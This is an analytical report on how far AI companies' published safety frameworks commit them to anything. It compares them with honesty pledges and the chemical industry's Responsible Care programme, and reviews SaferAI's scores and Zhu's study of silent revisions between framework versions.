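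Field trials of pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed results or found no effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small benefit across several experiments, but in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers sent dishonest messages 56% of the time without an oath and 41% with one, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

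If specific wording does help, that matters for if-then commitments. Nobody could punish the participants in the tax game, so a precise promise may restrain the person who makes it even without a penalty, perhaps because a vague one leaves more room for excuses. But even the best oath reduced the share of people who under-reported by only about 13 percentage points, an effect McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed.

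### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

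The codes required companies to carry out tasks but not to achieve particular results. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for instance, but it set its own targets, and in theory it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

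The first large test came in 2000, when King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which gave King and Lenox data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the facility on the difference:

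relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than others like it. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's facilities and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster after the programme began than before it, although non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the total alone could have made Responsible Care look like a success.

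Companies chose whether to join, so these results don't prove that the programme failed. Firms with stubborn pollution problems may have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly anyway. The programme would also look better than it was if firms that already planned to clean up joined for the publicity. King and Lenox first adjusted for size, public visibility, starting emissions and other measured differences. They then compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any difference that stays constant over time. Members still appeared to do worse, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Membership had grown only from 130 firms to 160 between 1990 and 1996, so there were few changes to learn from. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had brought no improvement than that it had done harm.

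Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for influences that push a company to join Responsible Care but don't directly affect the plant under study. Economists call such an influence an instrument. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper because Dow has already done some of the work. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change anything at its plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes after Dow joins, membership is the likely cause.

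Using this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that it then uses in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that such learning was negligible and tested this statistically. The size of the effect also depends on the data and the measure. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants and focused on pollution per employee, they found increases of 7–9% in some analyses and no clear change in others. They did not find that membership reduced pollution on average in either version.

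King and Lenox suggested that a safety programme could make pollution worse because membership works as a kind of insurance. When every company displays the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell good performers from bad ones, and a company that has an accident can point out that it followed accepted practice. This reduces the pressure on the worst polluters. An AI company's safety framework could have the same effect if customers and legislators treat its publication as proof that the company is careful.

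### After certification became compulsory

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002, partly because of calls for independent oversight, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares members' plants with others before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and instrumental variables to account for the choice to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years. They subtracted the change in accidents at non-members' facilities from the change at members', which removes any industry-wide trend. They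 found no significant effect, but accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

These results suggest that outside audits do not fix a weak code, but there are other possible explanations. The law had come to require most of what the programme did. Quality Digest reported that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988 and only 25% did by 2002, so by then even perfect compliance might have changed little. Auditors may also have checked that companies carried out the required tasks but not whether pollution fell, which would be a case of decoupling between means and ends.

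King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders" as well as audits, and pointed to the American nuclear industry. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute's programme highly successful. But it covered few companies, and regulation had already reduced competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain its success.

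### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The pledge experiments least resemble an AI company's situation. Participants made a promise, faced the temptation within minutes and decided alone. At an AI company, one group may write the framework, another may run the tests, and executives may decide on the release a year later. The stakes in the experiments were also much lower. The participants in Zickfeld and colleagues' trial evaded £738 in tax between them, while delaying a model can cost a company a large part of its revenue. The professionals in the ACM experiment risked nothing by giving an honourable answer, whereas an employee who objects to a real release may risk their career.

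Responsible Care is a closer match. Its members were competing firms that wanted to protect a shared reputation, set their own targets and graded their own progress. AI companies also choose their own thresholds, and many of their commitments depend on their own reports of what they did. But the chemical codes contained nothing like an if-then commitment. The Responsible Care studies are therefore the strongest evidence against the loosest parts of safety frameworks, and weaker evidence about a promise as definite as Larkfield's. Some AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators, which Responsible Care did not require in its first fifteen years.

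Nobody could repeat the chemical studies on AI companies today. King and Lenox needed hundreds of firms outside the programme for comparison, but only a few companies build the most capable models. Most of them have published frameworks, which leaves hardly any similar companies without one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where almost every firm adopts a code at about the same time.

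Emissions are also much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. A chemical plant releases something every year, and the law requires its owner to report how much. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because such rare events provide little information about a firm's performance. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes. Suppose twelve companies operate for ten years without one. If each company had run a 2.5% risk every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of such a clean record, so statisticians would not normally rule that risk out. At that level of risk, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the twelve companies would have a catastrophe in the eleventh year.

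## Studies that score what the frameworks say

If safety frameworks share the weakness of the ethics principles, their texts should leave open who must do what, and when. Researchers who read and scored the texts found that most frameworks are fairly definite about how the company decides on a release, and a few are definite about when it will test a model. The frameworks are much less definite about how much risk is too much and what would make the company stop.

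### What 84 sets of ethics guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical guidelines for AI and sorted the values in them into eleven groups. No value appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

These counts make the agreement look closer than it was, because each group covered many ideas. "Justice and fairness", for instance, included the absence of bias, equal access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. Jobin and colleagues found that documents that included the same value differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

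Some documents that called for transparency said developers should disclose their source code, while others said they should disclose how they used data, what their systems couldn't do, or how much money they had invested in AI. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it differed on whether it belonged to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry.

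### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed scoring of safety frameworks so far, which they have since revised. They scored the frameworks of all twelve companies on METR's list against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a model of good risk management that three of the researchers had helped to write, based partly on practice in nuclear power and aviation.

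Each criterion describes something that a framework might contain, such as a schedule for testing models. A framework scores 0% if the company doesn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it gives limited information. It scores 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for progressively fuller treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

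Two researchers divided the criteria and gave the first scores, which two others reviewed. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic's overall score is therefore

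(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
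| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied the highest-scoring clause for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

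Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point. Anthropic scored 50% for its promise to stop work if safeguards fall short, which counts for 3.25% of the total, and 75% for having an oversight body outside its board, which counts for 2.5%. Scoring one step (25 points) lower on both criteria would lower Anthropic's total by 25 × 0.0325 + 25 × 0.025 ≈ 1.4 points and would probably put OpenAI first. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the study discloses.

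### Where the frameworks are definite

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Six of those scored 75%, having stated their criteria and named the people who decide. A few companies were specific on other subjects. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its model weights. OpenAI explained in detail how its testers try to match the elicitation efforts of a real attacker. G42 promised a yearly external audit of its compliance, and both G42 and Anthropic set up ways for employees to report breaches anonymously.

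Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. A complete statement of risk tolerance would combine a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. No company gave a probability. Some described the harm but disagreed about its size. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

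Jobin and colleagues found the same pattern, with one word covering several meanings. But the frameworks have an advantage over the principles here, because OpenAI and xAI gave figures and readers can see how far apart the figures are.

Scores were lowest on a few other subjects. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. The median score for measures against loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was 6%. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising that outside evaluators could report their findings independently and without suppression.

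According to the argument from incentives, companies should promise firmly to run tests and loosely to stop work. The scores support only part of this. No company scored above 50% for its promise to stop, while Anthropic scored 100% for its testing schedule and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. But the median company scored 25% for stopping and only 5% for its schedule. Most companies had not firmly promised to test on time either, although testing is much cheaper than abandoning a release.

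### Whether the standard is too high

The overall score of 34% is less bad than it sounds because the study set a demanding standard. Nuclear engineers can use decades of operating records to estimate how often a part will fail. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so some criteria may require probabilities that nobody can supply. Stelling and colleagues accept this and call their criteria "aspirational".

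The combined best practice in the last row of the table partly answers the objection, since it contains only clauses that some company has already published. It scores 75% on governance and 39% on analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet, whereas good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. For example, seven companies didn't mention internal audit, and eight had no executive responsible for risk.

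The objection is therefore a better defense of the missing probabilities than of the zero scores for outside findings, because a company can promise not to suppress an evaluator's report without any scientific advance.

However, a clause that one company has published may not be feasible for another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company can easily make an ambitious promise if its models are nowhere near dangerous.

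### Discretionary language

Much of the looseness comes from discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", which leaves the company free to act or not. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses "may" in all four of the responses it lists to an imminent and seriously harmful event: telling the authorities, cutting off the users involved, shutting down the system and reviewing the event afterwards.

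Other companies hedged in different ways. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised that if it could not put required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This commits Anthropic to act, but "promptly" and "acceptable" let it decide how soon and how much, a kind of discretion that a search for the word "may" would miss.

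Companies also postponed the details. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to handling models that might reason their way around human control. That is probably an honest description of the science, but it gives outsiders no way to judge whether the company will be ready for such models.

Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. If a company promised to shut down its model at any sign of a catastrophe, a false alarm could cut off hospitals and other customers who depend on it. A company could deal with this by listing exceptions or naming an official who can delay the shutdown, but xAI's clause does neither.

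The scores also depend heavily on judgement when a commitment's language is discretionary. Stelling and colleagues called xAI's shutdown clause "heavily hedged" but gave it 50%, the same score they gave OpenAI's much firmer commitment to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold.

They were arguably too harsh on xAI elsewhere. They gave it 0% for setting a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, and wrote that no company had set one. But xAI had promised to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The criterion requires such a limit at every danger threshold, which may explain the zero, but 10% would be at least as defensible. The second pair of researchers reviewed existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks afresh, so the study doesn't measure how closely independent readers would agree.

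### Marginal-risk clauses

Several companies made their commitments depend on what competitors do. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

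OpenAI attached more conditions to its marginal-risk clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another company has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

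Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model may never reach the threshold, and Meta would not have to decide whether safeguards are needed.

A simple example shows the case for these clauses. Suppose Larkfield is still waiting for its filter to reach the 95% pass mark when its rival Brightwater releases an equally capable model with a filter that blocks only 80%. Criminals will use Brightwater's model, so Larkfield loses customers by waiting and protects hardly anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

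Under a clause like OpenAI's, Larkfield could lower its requirement from 95% to, say, 82%, provided it judged that this added little to the overall risk. If a third company then released a similar model with a filter that blocked 60%, Larkfield could lower its requirement again. Larkfield must stay "more protective" than the others, but the least careful company determines how low that limit is. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry.

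Larkfield's reasoning also does not account for the possibility that Brightwater will fix its filter. If it does, Larkfield's weaker filter becomes the easiest one to get past. A clause could require the company to restore its safeguards when the competitor improves its own.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announced a change and shared supporting information, as its clause requires. They can't easily check its judgement that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased, and the other conditions offer little protection if that judgement is wrong.

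### What OpenAI's framework requires of OpenAI

OpenAI came second in SaferAI's scoring. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a much harsher conclusion about the same document, the April 2025 version, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Using a method from the study of how objects shape what people do, they classified each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action.

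They first compared the framework with the 24 categories of AI risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks described in published research. They found that OpenAI requests testing for some of the risks in three categories and research on three more. It merely allows testing in the other 18, which include disinformation, fraud and loss of privacy. This shows that the framework is narrow, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because OpenAI wrote it for severe harms and tests for some of the other problems under separate policies.

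The findings about who holds power are more important. A group of senior OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints the group's members and can "approve or reject" its recommendations. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the framework does not require the board's approval before a release.

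OpenAI's duty to have safeguards in place before it releases a High-capability model seems weaker than it first appears. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 75% for its release protocol because the company described both clearly, but Coggins and colleagues found that the committee couldn't stop a release.

They also overstate some of their other conclusions. They wrote that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy or contract could require anything. They also concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, because OpenAI deleted the label "Medium" from its framework. OpenAI explained that the level had played no practical part in its work. The label triggered no action, so the framework still permits such releases, as it did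 before, but it's hard to see how deleting the label encourages them.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one framework and three sets of decision-makers, and did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with regulation.

### A firm clause and a loose clause compared

The difference between firm and loose wording is clearest when two clauses are compared on the same seven questions about who must act, when, and with what evidence. The firm clause, in Naver's *AI Safety Framework*, requires an evaluation of the company's most capable systems "every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x". Under the loose one, xAI's shutdown clause from August 2025, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it determines that running the system would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event".

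| Element | Naver's testing schedule | xAI's shutdown clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Naver | xAI |
| Trigger | Three months pass, or performance rises sixfold | xAI decides that the system makes a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely |
| Required act | Evaluate the system | None, since xAI "may" shut it down |
| By when | At three months, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold | No deadline; a shutdown would last until xAI had "a more targeted response" |
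| Evidence | The date of each evaluation, and a measure of performance | xAI's own judgement, and a review that it "may" carry out afterwards |
| Who can see it | Naver scored 0% for sharing its evaluation results | xAI "may publish" some information about its risk management |
| How the text may change | Naver issued a new framework in 2026 | xAI "plans to continuously review and adjust" its framework |

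If Naver evaluates a model in January and not again until June, it has broken its promise by missing the April date, whatever its managers think about the risk. xAI can't break its clause, even by leaving a dangerous system running, because the clause only says what xAI "may" do. Changing "may" to "will" wouldn't be enough to fix this, because xAI would still decide whether an increase in risk was unjustifiable.

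But Naver's clause is harder to check than it looks. Since Naver didn't promise to share its results, an outsider might never learn that it had missed the April date. The clause also depends on how "performance" is measured, and Naver (2024) proposed the amount of computing as an indicator when it explained the framework. If Naver relied on computing alone, a model trained with seven times as much as its predecessor would need to be evaluated before the quarterly date, while one trained with five times as much could wait. The same explanation calls quarterly evaluation "our goal", which is weaker than the wording of the schedule.

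Anthropic's schedule, the only one to score 100%, had a possible gap too. It called for a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one, or if effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown more than fourfold. A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition applied, and wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

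A precise commitment can also rely on the wrong measure. As a safeguard against loss of control, xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An outsider with the results could easily check this promise. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". SaferAI's scores record whether a company made a commitment, so they can't settle disputes about whether it chose a good one.

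### Old texts and actual conduct

Several of the documents that SaferAI scored have since changed. The scored version of Anthropic's policy was 2.2, and the current one is 3.4. In 2026 Naver replaced its framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which, Edaily reported, covers whole services rather than concentrating on individual models. xAI replaced the scored version within about four months with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and issued another version in June 2026. Such changes are common. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

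The scores describe the frameworks of 2025, and some would be different now. xAI scored 0% for its testing schedule, but in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) it promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The wording of the shutdown clause is almost unchanged and still includes "may".

Even an up-to-date score would describe only what a company has written. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a description of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's framework didn't mention the practice, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company no credit for it because they couldn't tell whether it was still in use. A company's score therefore depends on how thorough its document is, however careful or careless its staff are.

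SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The order reverses in ratings that also consider what companies do. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on a similarly wide range of evidence, also placed Google DeepMind higher.

### Internal learning and outside accountability

Stelling and colleagues say a framework can help a company work out how to manage new risks, and can let outsiders hold the company to its word. They conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. Discretionary language gives a company that is still learning the room it needs to change its tests and safeguards. But outsiders have only the text to go by, while employees can ask the managers who wrote "as appropriate" what it means.

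The published texts support the conclusion, but the study has little direct evidence that companies learn from their frameworks. Showing that would require records of how test results changed a company's decisions, and SaferAI scored only published policies. The evidence that the frameworks fall short on accountability is much stronger, because outsiders need clear wording to hold a company to its framework, and the wording can be checked directly. For example, xAI's shutdown clause, as written, imposes no duty that a regulator could enforce.

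## Studies that compare successive versions of the frameworks

A score for the current version of a framework doesn't show what the company removed from earlier ones. Stelling and colleagues could compare versions for two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, because both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. They found that several commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute extended the comparison to seven companies and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would tell a reader what had changed. For 64% of the changes that affected a commitment, the account would not have told the reader what changed, though in about half of those cases it did mention the subject.

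### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve companies on METR's list, along with everything each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two versions. Zhu paired each version with the next and traced 710 commitments across twelve of these pairs. A commitment that lasted through several versions counts once for each pair.

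The commitments range in strength from "must" to "may", and include plain statements of practice, such as "we test our models". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it. Some commitments had moved to another document or into a list of recommendations, and some were new. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

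A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is therefore material, but renumbering a threshold isn't. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, but dropping one that follows "for example" isn't, because the rule the example illustrated still applies.

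Zhu then read the company's account of the revision and classified each material change as announced, partly announced or silent. Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts this as announced, because a reader learns what changed and in which direction. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and lengthened the interval to twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but didn't say that the discussions would become less frequent, so the change is partly announced. A change is silent if the company's account doesn't mention even its general subject. The term describes the published record and doesn't imply a motive.

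### The silent revision rate

Zhu calculates the share of silent changes in two ways. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in the first revision of its framework, from the test version of December 2023 to version 2 in April 2025. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10.

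strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 ≈ 57%

lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 ≈ 24%

The table gives both rates for the eight revisions that Zhu traced and that came with some account from the company.

| Revision | Material changes | Words in the account | Separate items in the account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 3 | 67% | 31% |
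| OpenAI test version to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 12 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 3 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 7 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 291 | 6 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 3 | 71% | 25% |

These revisions contained 392 material changes in total. The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate was 30% (26% to 35%). The intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the 392 changes were independent, but one changelog, perhaps written by one person, can determine the result for dozens of them.

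The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu could not calculate a rate without one, so the ranking omits xAI even though it explained its revisions the least.

### Three changes in the companies' own words

| Company and revision | Before | After | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
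| OpenAI, test version to 2 | Safety tests for fine-tuned models | Models derived from a less dangerous one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | Nothing about this change |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted documents | Nothing about the revision |

Google DeepMind's sentence defines the level at which a model has sped up AI research enough to require special safeguards. Under the old wording, an outsider who could show that progress had doubled since 2020–2024 would have had a strong case that a model had reached the level. The new wording gives no number or comparison period. The revision also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could speed up research but that nobody has yet used that way no longer qualifies. By Zhu's rule about examples, the loss of "2x"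 alone might not count as material, since it followed "e.g.", but the lost baseline and the narrower verb do count. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) exempts models from testing if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises them from a model below the High threshold. Distilling a model means training a smaller one to imitate it, fine-tuning means training it further, and quantising means storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Most of these derived models are probably no more dangerous than the original, and testing each one would waste effort. The exemption lapses if there is "reason to believe"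 that capability has risen significantly, but a company that skips the tests has fewer ways to find such a reason.

The changelog in the same document has twelve items and doesn't mention the footnote. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed it and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025), though he was happy overall to see the update. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned people not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. OpenAI had introduced the list with the words "key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete.

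The list also omits a change to outside testing. In the test version, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In Version 2, it promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

xAI's February document was a draft, which makes its later retreat somewhat less serious. The draft said that outside red teams would test xAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the August version, only the sentence about sharing documents. Zhu matched the promise to a different sentence, about testing without the outsiders, and also classed the change as a weakening.

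### Most changes weakened a commitment

The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments. Companies materially changed 306 of them, and 230 of those changes (75%, with an interval of 70% to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Weakenings were the majority of changes in nine of the twelve pairs, and the overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. Mixed changes count as weakened, and excluding them lowers the share to 70%.

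But the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. An addition may be trivial or leave much to the company's discretion, so 48% is too favorable to the companies. But 75% on its own wrongly suggests that the frameworks are steadily losing substance.

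Counting also gives every change the same weight. In OpenAI's revision, 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments weakened them, although OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", with a more sensible structure and more attention to misaligned models inside the company, but also underspecified and inadequate. The count and this assessment can both be right, because a document can become better thought out while its individual promises bind the company less.

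On the strict reading, companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings, with 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Subtracting one set of figures from the other shows that companies partly announced 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. They were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to say which way a weakened commitment had moved. Microsoft's phrase "adjusting the update cadence" is typical. This pattern is better evidence that companies describe weakenings vaguely than that they conceal them.

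Zhu thinks the pattern fits a decoupling of policy from practice better than an innocent failure to track details, because such a failure should affect strengthenings as much as weakenings. Zhu also offers a less suspicious explanation, that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

### Lists, long explanations and redlines

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, about forty times as long as Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its main promises, but two-thirds of the material changes still counted as silent on the strict reading, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's list had the lowest rate of silent changes of the eight on the same reading, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework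 v3.1* noted that version 3.1 was the company's only version without a press release.

Suppose Larkfield lowers the pass mark for its filter from blocking 95% of dangerous requests to blocking 90%. In a long essay, it might write that it has "modernised its approach to release decisions" and spend three pages on the reasons without telling readers that the filter may now let through twice as many dangerous requests. In a list of separate changes, the edit would need its own line, such as "The filter must now block 90% of dangerous requests, down from 95%." The writer would have to name the commitment and would find it awkward to leave out whether it had become weaker or stronger.

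Zhu's numbers support this only weakly. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, while the correlation with length in words was only −0.24. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that every account with more items had a lower rate.) Neither correlation is statistically significant, which with eight pairs would require a size of about 0.74. Microsoft and OpenAI also both published one item for every 3.5 material changes, yet their strict rates were 86% and 57%, so the content of the items must have mattered as well as their number. Zhu also found strict rates of 61% for accounts in list form and 70% for narrative ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

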